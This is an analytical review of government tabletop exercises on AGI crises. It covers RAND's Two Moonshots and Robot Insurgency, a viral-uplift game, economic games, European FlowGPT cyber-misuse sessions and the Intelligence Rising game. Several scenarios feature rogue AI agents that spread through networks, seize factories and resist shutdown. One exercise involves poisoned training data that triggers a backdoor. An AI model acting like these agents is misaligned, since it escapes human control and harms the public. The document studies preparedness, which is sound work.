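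There is no clear sign that any AI developer's staff played in Two Moonshots. RAND's summary doesn't identify the players. Each run had ten to 16 of them, which would make 60 to 96 places in total. Girven mentions "industry leaders" among the participants in the series as a whole, which could mean people from AI companies but could equally mean people from banks or chip makers. In the Robot Insurgency report, Smith and colleagues divide their players into current or former principals, other government staff, and senior and junior analysts, with no category for company employees. That exercise had a different scenario and different players, so it is only weak evidence about Two Moonshots.

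Two Moonshots has players advise the President under a simulated National Security Advisor, so any employee of an AI developer who took part would have acted as a government adviser and would not have made the company's decisions. The company existed only in the briefing. RAND's researchers wrote its claim and its request, and the expert who gave the briefing answered questions about it. The players could recommend conditions for government support, but nobody represented the company to negotiate or reject them.

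The scenario has the company come to Washington voluntarily, so the exercises did not test whether a company would do so. In the case Wasil and colleagues describe, by contrast, worried employees do not know whom in government to contact. A company that asks for help gives officials leverage, since they can demand access to the model in return. One that already had enough money and computing power might keep quiet, or announce its success to customers and investors first.

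Officials who wanted to speed up American progress also tended to treat the company's progress as the country's. This is partly reasonable, because a US company is subject to US law and China's programme is not. But the company has its own investors and customers, and public money alone would not give the government a say over what it does with the model.

The company's control over its own technology also does not seem to have been a central concern. The players who worried most about safety turned to diplomacy with China. RAND's summary mentions no proposal to make the American company pause or to place its model under guard, although that model was the only system in the scenario that might already have been AGI. This may be partly because the scenario presents the company as asking for help and not as a source of danger. Someone playing the company's chief executive could have made the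 problem harder by refusing an inspection or by admitting that its safety staff were uneasy about the model.

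## RAND's exercises on rogue agents, a cyber surprise, an engineered virus and mass unemployment

In Two Moonshots, a company told Washington about a success, but in most of RAND's other AGI scenarios, AI has already done harm. Uncontrolled agents attack infrastructure, an AI-generated virus escapes, or workers lose their jobs faster than governments can help them. Robot Insurgency is the best documented of these and deals most directly with loss of control.

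### Twenty-six deaths and no culprit

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Smith and colleagues set the crisis in late 2025 or early 2026. In the first turn, the Principals Committee meets after a massive cyberattack on "cyber-physical systems", which are machines controlled by software, such as autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power equipment. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, there are disruptions across the country, and US intelligence reports similar attacks around the world. Nobody can say who is responsible. The government is considering military options against states that may be involved, and a shutdown of digital systems to contain any AI agents. The players must advise the President on whom to blame, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

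The second turn takes place a week later. The players learn that AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and have begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown. The players review their earlier advice and decide what to recommend now.

The scenario covers both a state that uses AI for a large cyberattack and an AI that acts on its own. Smith and colleagues see these risks as related because a rogue agent would, at least at first, have to act through computer networks. In the first hours, officials might see the same damage in either case. The RAND team gave more of the scenario to loss of control because it could do so much harm, though they acknowledged that nobody knows what form it would take. They also made small changes to the scenario and the proposed courses of action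 between runs, so the four groups did not face exactly the same problem.

### Why the culprit mattered so much

In every run, the players discussed who was most likely to have carried out the attack, and their advice depended on the answer:

| Suspected attacker | What the players thought it would require | China's place in the response |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treating the attack as an act of war and moving first to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
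| Terrorists | A broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI agent | Locking down networks quickly, across borders, before the agent spread further | Necessary partner |

The players considered these responses mutually exclusive, but the main conflict is over how to treat China. A government cannot easily mobilise against Beijing in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its help in securing the world's networks. A coalition against terrorists and an international effort against a rogue agent are much more compatible, since the United States would want China in both. The committee's most urgent question was therefore whether China was responsible.

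If the United States wrongly blamed China, it would lose the partner it most needed while the rogue agents kept spreading. It might also wrongly blame a rogue agent and share details of its damaged networks with the government that had attacked them. Waiting for better evidence would avoid both mistakes, but the players also feared further attacks. They said uncertainty about what might come next would push them towards more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. A real committee would also feel pressure to act before it knew who was responsible.

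The exercise made this problem easier by giving players the answer at the start of the second turn, with no dispute between agencies about whether it was right. A group that had recommended mobilising against China a week earlier would now need Chinese cooperation, but the script was fixed and nobody played China, so Beijing could not refuse or demand something in return. If similar attacks had hit China and the agents were running on an American model, Chinese officials might reasonably have suspected the United States.

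RAND also withheld the culprit's identity in the first turn and invited the players to discuss attribution, which partly explains why attribution is so prominent in the findings. The more useful result is that the players worked out for themselves which responses would conflict.

### Whose agents were they?

Players in all four runs suggested that the government invest in analysing and attributing AI-enabled attacks quickly. They wanted to be able to trace an agent to its origin or owner, and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. These abilities would still have mattered after the second turn, because "a rogue AI agent" doesn't explain where the agents came from. They might have escaped from an American or Chinese company, or a criminal might have modified an open-weight model and lost control of it. Investigators would need to question different people in each case.

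The developer of the underlying model could probably help faster than anyone else. Its engineers could compare a captured agent with their own models and search the company's records for when something went wrong. If the model was open-weight, they might still recognise it but would have no record of who had started it. In their findings, Smith and colleagues describe AI labs as a source of expertise, not as possible suspects. Some players wanted the government to have its own team for analysing models, while others suggested arranging to bring in the labs at short notice, since the labs might have more advanced capabilities. Neither group seems to have considered that the lab they called might have built the agents, in which case its lawyers might advise its staff, who would be the best witnesses, to say very little.

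### Measures for any culprit

The players could not settle who was to blame, so they looked for "no-regret" responses that would make sense whoever was responsible. They proposed strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems, isolating data centres the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

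The "no-regret" label fits stronger defences well, but not the isolation of data centres. If a data centre turned out to be clean, the government would have cut off its customers, possibly including a hospital or a bank, for nothing. The players recognised that emergency measures would have large social and economic side effects, and they asked for estimates that nobody could give them.

They also did not know which systems to unplug first, and fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which is too broad to help much in setting priorities. In every run, players doubted that the government could shut down cyber-physical systems on a large scale, so they asked for ways to switch off only the riskiest ones. That would require a record of which systems are in use and where, agreements with the companies that make and operate them, and possibly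 shutdown switches and manual backups. Many of the robots might be imported, so the response would also involve foreign manufacturers.

Some players thought the switches would have to be physical parts of the machines, since an attacker who controlled a robot's software might block a command to turn it off. But a switch that lets the government turn off thousands of machines at once is also an attractive target. Players raised concerns about security and civil rights in two runs that worked backwards from the crisis to measures the government could have taken earlier.

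### Fighting something that does not answer

Once the players knew they faced AI agents, every group wanted to counterattack, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which would disable other electronics in the area as well as those running the agents. They asked for rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly on computer networks. They also wanted an analysis of its psychology and motives so that they could try to communicate with it, though it is unclear how anyone would produce one for an agent that stays silent.

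All four groups said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital, and wanted a back channel to Beijing set up in advance. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis. All four recommended large-scale coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society. Players in only one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications networks this coordination would depend on. This important objection shows the value of repeating an exercise with different people.

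Players in two groups disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought that civilians might have to act as a kind of civil defence, even destroying machines that could be dangerous. Others replied that vigilantes could make the damage worse by wrecking equipment the country needed to end the crisis. They agreed only that the government would need effective messages whatever it decided.

Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if the agents had spread as far as the second turn suggested. They therefore emphasized preparation, including backup systems for finance, food and health care. Yet none of the seven capabilities and five playbooks that Smith and colleagues list concerns a developer's own precautions, such as monitoring its agents, limiting what they can reach or protecting a model from theft. If a response is hopeless once the agents have spread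 that far, those precautions deserve at least as much attention as shutdown switches in robots. They were probably omitted because the players acted as a committee convened after the attack, and the scenario included no company whose practices they could question.

### Who was in the room

Smith and colleagues give the number of players of each kind in each run, and the totals follow by addition:

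| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Seventeen of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and 11 of them played in the fourth run. The other three runs had 33 analysts and six officials. The findings therefore reflect policy analysts' views of what the government would need at least as much as officials' views. The officials were well chosen and included former deputy secretaries. RAND invited serving staff from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and from the intelligence agencies.

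Comparing the groups would have been useful, because the fourth run had only officials, while nine of the 12 players in the third were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues often note how many runs a point came up in, but not which ones. A reader can't tell whether it was the officials or the junior analysts who worried about public panic, or who noticed that the telephones might not work. Anyone thinking of spending money on the list would want to know if the officials consistently asked for different things.

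Developers' staff probably didn't take part. The table has no row for them, and RAND looked for participants among officials whose offices dealt with AI or might be affected by it, its own analysts, and outside analysts at universities and think tanks. The Day After method does allow industry participants. An earlier series about attacks on information systems, described in RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, included representatives of the telecommunications and information systems industries alongside senior national security officials. That exercise ran six times over five months and used a crisis in which Iran threatened Saudi Arabia.

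Company players would have been useful in Robot Insurgency because many of the proposals depended on firms. The government would have needed AI labs to analyse the agents, network owners to report what the agents were doing, and manufacturers to turn off their machines. Some players in every run also argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI-enabled defences, and wanted a plan for continuing AI research and development during an attack. That could conflict with the proposal to isolate suspect data centres, since developers might be building the defences there. Someone from a developer could have told the committee how much work would stop if a particular data centre went offline, and whether the company could move that work elsewhere.

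### A suspected accident inside a lab

The agents in Robot Insurgency are already everywhere when the committee learns about them. Another exercise from the same spring began at a much earlier stage, when the problem might still have been confined to one company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes this crisis simulation, which Mariami Tkeshelashvili and Jennifer Tang ran on 8 April 2025 alongside a Johns Hopkins University technology symposium in Washington. The players first heard about the institute's research on AI risks, then received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI lab. Later information pointed to foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had achieved AGI.

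This exercise nearly reverses RAND's sequence. Players began with a possible accident and then had to ask whether a foreign power was involved, whereas in Robot Insurgency they begin with a possible foreign attack and learn that AI agents carried it out. The order could matter a good deal, because a group that has spent an hour thinking about a laboratory accident may be slow to accept evidence of sabotage, and a group that has been planning against China may resist the idea that nobody ordered the attack. Neither exercise was designed to measure this effect.

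The players represented US bodies, including the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors, including China. Having someone play China was an advantage over RAND's format, because the American team had to deal with another player's decisions. The institute describes the roles as stakeholders "within the national security ecosystem" and doesn't mention a role for the lab where the suspected accident happened. Some people from industry may have played other roles, since the symposium drew participants from industry, government and research.

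The crisis might have looked quite different with a developer at the table. Officials could have asked the American company what had happened instead of relying on intelligence to find out. The company's players might have said that they were still investigating, played down the signs, or asked for help in cutting the model off from the internet. A truthful answer would have been far more useful at this stage, when the accident was still only suspected, than in Robot Insurgency's second turn, when containment at the source was no longer possible.

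The institute doesn't report what the teams decided, but it says they struggled with verification, proportionate response, containment, and legal and ethical limits. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events, and doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all. His doubt somewhat weakens the case for the playbooks that RAND's players kept asking for. A government can still prepare the parts of a response that many crises share, such as how to reach a lab's management at night and who may examine a model.

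### Cyber Surprise

Girven named Cyber Surprise among the scenarios that RAND would cover after Two Moonshots. RAND has since reported on it and four other scenarios in a synthesis of 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. The others are Business and Civil Society, European Energy, Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula, and Remote Control. In each scenario, AGI advances faster than governance, and the players have to decide on immediate and longer-term responses.

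RAND's summary doesn't break down the 26 games or their players by scenario, or say what Cyber Surprise's players disagreed about. It describes the games' common subject as a period in which "social legitimacy, economic stability, and technical control might collapse". Pooling the games makes sense for finding needs common to very different crises, but it is less helpful for judging a particular scenario, because a cyberattack and an energy crisis in Korea raise different questions about what AI companies know and what the government can ask of them. Comparing Cyber Surprise with Robot Insurgency would be especially useful. If Cyber Surprise's players also found that attribution decided their advice, the finding would depend less on a single script.

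### An engineered virus

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, who were senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. "Uplift" is the usual term for how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, which causes a global pandemic. Meanwhile, several states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons with the help of AI.

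The players disagreed about several questions:

- whether AI is a "force multiplier" for biological threats or a "game changer"
- whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them
- which actions should trigger escalation, and how to deter them
- how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

The kind of uplift AI provides should affect the choice between restricting models and pursuing people. If AI mainly makes trained biologists faster, the number of dangerous people stays fairly small and intelligence agencies can try to watch them. If it lets untrained people make a virus, there are too many to watch, and restricting the models becomes much more attractive. But restrictions would come too late for an open-weight model, because people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies.

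Officials need experiments and tests, rather than debate, to determine how much uplift a model gives. A developer would run many of these on its own models before release. The developer would also have to carry out most restrictions, by refusing certain requests or checking who its customers are. Its staff could have told the players which restrictions they already used and how often people got around them.

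The players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. This is a sensible choice for a group that couldn't agree about AI, because early detection helps whether a virus comes from a laboratory, a terrorist or an animal. The no-regret measures in Robot Insurgency have the same advantage but more side effects. Surveillance also requires little from AI developers, which may be part of its appeal to a government that doesn't know what it could get from them. The players also asked for closer monitoring of who was acquiring AI-enabled weapons and for more intelligence and counterintelligence work, which are more specific to a race between states and armed groups.

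### Mass unemployment and companies as rivals

In the economic games, the crisis comes from companies adopting AI that works, and doesn't require an attack or the loss of control of a model. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* describes 26 games that its researchers ran between April 2025 and May 2026, using scenarios called "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society". The players included former officials, leaders from business and civil society, AI policy experts and think-tank researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia. The usual ten to 16 players per game would give a total of 260 to 416 places, though some people may have played more than once.

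In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining schemes, unemployment insurance or job programmes could respond. They also warned that paying for help would be difficult, because if output grows while employment falls, the government collects less income tax just as more people need support. To fund a larger unemployment programme, the government would need another source of revenue, such as taxes on the companies or owners who gained. Those companies might then move their profits abroad, so RAND recommends international coordination on AI taxation and trade.

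Players found no easy way to handle competition with China. Adopting AI faster could deepen unrest at home, but adopting it more slowly could mean the United States loses economic and geopolitical ground. The same dispute divided the players in Two Moonshots, but in this exercise the harm from moving fast falls on workers, who are also voters.

The players also repeatedly feared that a few developers could gain enough power to rival governments. These companies might resist oversight, capture political processes and concentrate enough wealth to destabilise democracy. The officials in Two Moonshots had often wanted to give a developer capital, looser energy rules and sensitive data. The two positions may be consistent, since different people played and the time horizons differ. But officials who help a company in an emergency may give it some of the power that players in the economic games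 feared.

Several of RAND's recommendations would make governments less dependent on AI companies. It proposes that governments build the capacity to evaluate frontier systems themselves instead of relying on what labs report. It also calls for playbooks for dealing with dominant AI firms, with measures ranging from sharing information to emergency intervention. RAND's summary doesn't define emergency intervention, which could mean anything from an order to delay a release to a government takeover. A company would probably respond very differently depending on which of these the playbook included. Other recommendations include monitoring the labour market in real time, emergency spending that starts automatically when job losses pass a set level, and trials of shorter working weeks, universal basic income and national service.

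It is unclear whether the business leaders included anyone from an AI developer. If not, the fear of the developers' power came from people who might regulate them, compete with them or lose work because of them. The fear could still be well founded, but nobody had to defend the companies, for instance by arguing that competition would limit each one's power.

Notetakers filled in a standard template, an internal AI tool combined the notes from the 26 games, and RAND then reviewed the result for accuracy and completeness. Such a tool is good at finding points that many groups raised, but it may be worse at picking out a valuable remark made only once, such as the warning about compromised telephones in Robot Insurgency.

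### What recurs and what belongs to one scenario

The most consistent request across the scenarios is for people in government who can examine an AI system themselves. In Two Moonshots they would have checked a company's claim, and in Robot Insurgency they would have studied a captured agent. The economic games led to the recommendation for independent evaluation. The need is probably real, since it comes up in such different crises. But RAND wrote all these scenarios, and the players in Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency acted as government advisers, who were likely to ask for a stronger government in any crisis.

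They also kept asking for some standing arrangement with the developers. What they wanted from it varied with the part that the developers had in the story:

| Scenario | The developers' part | What the players wanted or debated |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | A company claims AGI and asks for support | A framework for working together, and a check of the claim |
| Robot Insurgency | Labs have expertise that the government lacks | A quick way to bring them in |
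| Viral Uplift | Developers make the models that others misuse | Whether to restrict the models |
| Economic games | A few firms become very powerful | Playbooks that extend to emergency intervention |

In a real emergency, one company could fit all four descriptions. If its agents escaped, it might be the best source of advice on stopping them, ask the government for protection, and be powerful enough to refuse an inspection. A framework written for a cooperative partner could fail if the company refused, and one written for a dangerous rival might discourage it from contacting the government at all. RAND's accounts of these scenarios mention no player who made a developer's decisions, so they don't show which framework a company would accept.

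Other needs were specific to one scenario. Early biological warning was the first priority only in the virus exercise, and only the economic games produced proposals for emergency spending and new taxes. Rules of engagement for AI agents and an analysis of their motives came from Robot Insurgency. Some of these are easy to justify anyway, since disease surveillance also helps against natural epidemics and unemployment insurance helps in ordinary recessions. Rules for fighting a rogue agent have no everyday use, so a department will struggle to fund them.

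Smith and colleagues plan to combine results across scenarios to find capabilities that would help in several of them, much as Mengesha and colleagues recommend for AI crises in general. Business and Civil Society appears in both sets of 26 games, so RAND may have counted some games twice. RAND's synthesis of 17 games played in Europe or with European scenarios may also overlap with the others. Counting how often a need comes up would also undervalue some of the most important ones. One of the more specialised requests in Robot Insurgency is for a back channel to Beijing about rogue agents. If agents did spread across the world's networks, that channel could matter more than anything players asked for in every game.

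## Cabinet exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France

Players in Two Moonshots often wanted to help an American AI company with money, energy and data. In three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, senior officials acted as the cabinet of a country that had already publicly backed and funded an AI developer when play began. Criminals were using that developer's model for large-scale cyberattacks, and the cabinet had to protect the country from them.

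*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) presents the findings from the exercises. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Each of the three sessions had 15 to 20 players and two turns in RAND's Day After format.

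### FlowGPT and its competitor

The fictional model in turn 1 is called FlowGPT. Its developer is a "national champion", a company the state supports because it wants a strong domestic producer. In turn 2, a competing open-weight model appears that is just as capable but has few safeguards.

In turn 1, the cabinet can press the developer to check its customers' identities, close the criminals' accounts or take FlowGPT offline, and it can threaten to stop the funding. The organisers added the open-weight model to remove this leverage. Once criminals can download an equally good model, they no longer need FlowGPT accounts, and nobody can recall their copies. Further restrictions on FlowGPT would then mainly affect law-abiding customers, including security teams that use it to find weaknesses before attackers do.

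Without turn 2, a group could have pressed the company into better safeguards and thought the problem was solved. The open-weight model makes players consider what they would do when no company can stop the attacks. This is a fair problem to pose, since *From Foresight to Execution*, by Clingendael, the Dutch institute of international relations, had already listed the uncontrolled spread of open-source models as a risk in one of its three imagined futures.

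The organisers made the open-weight model equivalent to FlowGPT, which made the measures from turn 1 look less useful than they might be in practice. If the open-weight model were six months behind, restrictions on FlowGPT would give the government six months to repair vulnerable systems.

France had held an AI exercise at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025. *AI & Cyber* (2025), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI's briefing for facilitators, describes attackers who secretly poison an AI system's training data and later trigger a backdoor. The fictional victims include an airport and an AI supplier. The AI system was a target, as in CISA's exercises, whereas FlowGPT is the attackers' tool.

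### From scientific evidence to decisions

The organisers based the exercises on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI's capabilities, its risks and the available safeguards. More than 100 experts wrote it, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report makes no specific policy recommendations. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026) reports that Stephen Clare, one of the report's two lead writers, compared it to the work of the UN's climate panel.

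A minister who has read such a review may still not know how to respond to an attack. The exercises were meant to help senior officials engage with these risks in practice by making them choose a response on incomplete evidence. The two projects also shared people and institutions. Clare is a co-author of the exercise report, and AISI and Mila provided the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose advisory panel has nominees from all three countries.

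This link gives the cyber threat in the scenario a firmer basis than a group of writers could have supplied alone, but it doesn't make the whole scenario probable. The organisers invented the state-funded champion and the equally capable competitor, and the players' recommendations depend heavily on both. Unlike the Safety Report, which is neutral, the exercise report sets out priorities for governments.

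### When an attack becomes a national crisis

Players in all three sessions debated when the pace and scale of AI-enabled attacks would turn a routine operational problem into a national crisis. In Robot Insurgency, 26 people had died in one day before the committee met, so players already faced a national crisis. Criminal use of FlowGPT could build up more slowly. Police and cybersecurity agencies deal with ransomware every week, and each new case might look like one they already know how to handle.

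Suppose criminals disable the computers of three hospitals on Monday, a port on Wednesday and forty small firms by Friday. Each victim reports to a different authority, and none of the incidents would normally reach the cabinet. If FlowGPT is behind all of them, the following week could be much worse, but someone has to notice that the incidents are connected.

Without clear triggers, the players spent time debating what they faced instead of responding. Shamir and colleagues therefore list agreeing on escalation thresholds in advance as one of the priorities. A threshold could be a number of essential services offline at once, or evidence that one model is involved in attacks on several sectors. The number of services offline is easier to check, but it may reach the threshold too late. Evidence about the model could come earlier, but the government may need the developer's records to get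 it.

The exercises probably made this problem easier than it would be in reality. The players were already sitting as a cabinet, so somebody had evidently decided the attacks deserved ministers' attention. An exercise that gave duty officers scattered reports and didn't mention FlowGPT would better test whether the warning would reach ministers.

### The conflict of interest of a state that backs a developer

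Acting against FlowGPT's developer, which Shamir and colleagues call a "strategic asset", meant admitting a failure of governance and accepting political and economic damage. The minister who had announced the funding might have to explain why the government was now shutting the product down. If the company collapsed, the public money would be lost and foreign competitors would gain its customers.

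These consequences could distort the cabinet's judgment before it decides anything. A company under suspicion has a reason to play down the danger. A government would normally be sceptical of the company's reassurances, but one that has staked its reputation on the company also wants them to be true.

They also weaken the government's bargaining position. The state can threaten to withdraw public money, but the developer may doubt the threat if it knows that ministers cannot let the company fail. The best time to set conditions is therefore before the government pays. A grant agreement could give government testers access to each new model and require the company to report serious misuse within hours. It could also leave the decision to suspend the model to someone other than the ministry that awarded the grant.

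European governments still have good reasons to support their own developers. In June 2026, Euronews (2026) reported that the Trump administration had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models, which further boosted Europe's plans for technological independence. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) urges the EU to reduce its strategic dependence on American frontier models, and also recommends real-time monitoring and investment in AI defences. Following that advice could leave a European government in much the same position as the cabinet in the FlowGPT scenario.

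The European Commission might be less conflicted than a national cabinet because it would have less to lose if one country's champion failed. But it also wants Europe to have strong AI companies, and the champion's government could lobby it. The Commission has had broad powers to investigate AI companies under the EU's AI Act since the summer of 2026, and it has sent more than 30 requests for information to companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to La Gazette France's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*.

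The exercises can't show how much the conflict of interest changed the players' decisions, because the published findings include no comparison group. RAND could run the same scenario with a FlowGPT built by an American company that had received no money from the players' government. If those players acted sooner or demanded more, that would be good evidence that state backing had restrained the players in the original exercises.

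### A risk known only from the developer's account

The cabinet had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT independently, so it relied on the developer's voluntary risk assessments, which might have been biased. The players had to decide how strict to be without knowing how much the model added to what criminals could already do.

A real case from April 2026 shows that this problem involves both the skill to test a model and permission to do so. Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from public release because of the model's hacking abilities. Farrell (2026) recounts in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that AISI published its own tests within six days of the announcement. The model was the first to complete all 32 steps of AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network without human help. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes AISI as the only body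 outside the United States that received access to judge the model's safety.

The German government at first had no access to Mythos, according to dpa-AFX's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*. The EU's cybersecurity agency negotiated for months before it could test the model, La Gazette France reports, and the US government had restricted the model's distribution abroad. Hiring more experts would not have solved this lack of access.

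A government may have to choose between a foreign developer it can't inspect and a domestic champion. The domestic company would probably be easier to inspect, since the government could make access a condition of its support, but the government would be more reluctant to punish it if the inspection went badly.

### The company had no player

All the players described in RAND's summary were senior officials with cabinet roles. The summary mentions no role for an AI company's staff, so FlowGPT's developer apparently appeared only in the briefing, like the company in Two Moonshots.

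This matters for the finding that governments depended on what the developer chose to share. The organisers decided what FlowGPT's developer would share, so its reticence was an assumption of the exercise rather than an observed result. A player from a real developer might have shared everything immediately, asked for legal protection before sharing anything, or threatened to move the company abroad.

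Turn 2 would have given that player a very different role. With the open-weight model in circulation, FlowGPT's developer is no longer the only source of danger, and its engineers may be best able to predict what the other model can do. A cabinet that had publicly humiliated the company in turn 1 might now need its help, and the company could ask for a lot in return.

### Other choices the players faced

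Proposals for protecting critical infrastructure ranged from restricting access to FlowGPT to simulating attacks on vulnerable systems. These could conflict, because the people simulating the attacks might want to use the model. Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense* reported in May 2026 that the French company Mistral was in talks with European banks about a cybersecurity model. A bank that relied on such a model would want an exemption from any shutdown.

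Players also discussed whether to share threat intelligence only within small groups of trusted countries or more widely, even with potential adversaries. Wider sharing could give attackers details of weaknesses that have not been fixed. But an open-weight model can be used against any country, and criminals can route attacks through a country that has not been warned.

Another recurring subject was how to use the crisis to make lasting institutional changes, since the crisis would attract attention, money and political will. That is plausible, though finance ministers might be less willing to provide money a year after the attacks stopped.

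RAND summarizes the three sessions together, without comparing the countries. A comparison would be particularly useful for judging the conflict of interest, because French players could have had Mistral in mind and might have defended FlowGPT's developer more strongly than players from a country with no obvious national champion.

### Which recommendations came from play

Shamir and colleagues list six priorities. Some seem to rest on what the players did, while others follow almost directly from the way the organisers wrote the scenario:

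| Priority | Most likely origin |
|---|---|
| Escalation thresholds agreed in advance | Play: the groups lost time debating what they faced |
| Systematic reviews of cyber defences | Play, if players were describing their real agencies |
| Specific messages for the most exposed organisations | Play: the groups preferred these to broad warnings or silence |
| Independent capacity to evaluate AI risks | Scenario: the government had no such capacity |
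| International frameworks that can start quickly | Earlier proposals |
| Structured information from developers | Scenario, though the use of funding and procurement as leverage may have come from players |

The defence reviews may be the most valuable item. Agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so they could not decide what to protect first. If the officials knew of this gap from their own work, the exercises uncovered a real weakness that an outside analyst might have missed, but the gap may only reflect information that the briefing left out.

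The preference for targeted messages also seems to have come from discussion, although nobody played the public or a worried hospital director. Britain did something similar after the Mythos tests. According to Farrell, two days after AISI published its results, the government wrote an open letter to business leaders that described the risk and recommended what to do.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock*, published in March 2026, had already proposed several of the other ideas: trigger conditions for crisis decisions, treaty frameworks ready for rapid use, and a formal crisis role for AI safety and security institutes. The exercises added something on trigger conditions, because the players showed what might go wrong without them, but much less on treaty frameworks. The players reportedly found negotiations too slow, but RAND's summary doesn't mention anyone playing another government,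 so the delay was presumably either scripted or assumed by the players.

The organisers also had their own views before they reported. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which Shamir co-wrote, called for a European preparedness plan in December 2025. AISI is the kind of independent evaluator that the exercise report recommends. Neither fact makes the advice wrong, and the Mythos case supports it quite well. But these three exercises are weak evidence for independent evaluation, because the players could hardly have concluded that a government unable to check the developer's claims was well prepared.

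Germany had begun to act before the report came out. In June 2026 its National Security Council decided to set up an AI security institute modelled on the British one, and the digital minister said it should test new models such as Mythos quickly. The institute will start as a virtual body drawing on two existing agencies. The European Commission's AI Office has also hired a consortium led by the consultancy Capgemini to develop tests for cyber risks and assess models on demand, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. The institute and the consortium could each give a future cabinet its own assessment of a model like FlowGPT, provided the developer gives them access.

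## Intelligence Rising, a game of states and companies in an AI race

Intelligence Rising has players who represent AI companies, which RAND's exercises apparently did not. Usually two of the four teams are companies, and the other two are the governments of the United States and China. Every team can develop advanced AI and can bargain with, spy on or attack the others, which makes the game a wargame as well as a tabletop exercise.

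Intelligence Rising began in 2017, when Shahar Avin of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) visited Oxford and joined a three-person role play about the future of AI. It "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. Avin then developed the idea with two other researchers, Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox. Their paper *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020) reports that by early 2020 they had held more than 30 events for groups of three to 70 people. At first, players chose their own roles and did whatever they liked, so the outcome depended heavily on the facilitator's view of the world. The team later added fixed roles and rules, which made the games more alike.

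Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of the game in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, which draws on 43 runs between September 2020 and July 2024, with almost 200 hours of play. They designed the game mainly for teaching, and want to use it to explore plausible futures and make people more aware of catastrophic risks from AI.

### What a team can do

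A run usually has eight to 12 players, two or three to a team, and takes four to five hours. Each team has a budget and three kinds of power. Hard power is military force, soft power is influence over opinion, law and world events, and cyber power is the ability to hack others and to keep them out. Each team also has AI research capacity, often called "talent", which represents researchers, data and computing power combined.

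In each turn a team takes two policy actions and divides its research capacity among projects. A policy action can be anything the players can describe, such as a tax, a treaty or a naval blockade. The limit makes attention scarce, so a government that uses one action on an election and the other on a trade dispute has no action left for AI that turn.

Research follows a "technology tree", a chart of which advances depend on which others. It has two lanes, one for language and models of the world and one for systems that learn by trial and reward in increasingly complex environments. Each advance opens up new products and capabilities. For instance, a general language model attracts talent, and automated propaganda adds soft power. Many advances also bring "concerns", harmful side effects that players can spend actions to reduce. The fourth and highest level leads either to AGI, which in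 this game means a system that pursues goals on its own, or to comprehensive AI services, a collection of specialised systems that together can do as much. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call both "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

All teams commit to their moves before they know what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves everything at once. Teams can keep their research secret, and one of their actions. The slides that introduce players to the game, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, require the other action to be public. They also set out how a game is won or lost:

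- A team wins if its budget or one of its powers is three points above the next highest for a full turn.
- A team wins if it safely develops AGI or comprehensive AI services.
- Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero.
- Everyone loses if a team develops either technology with insufficient safety measures.

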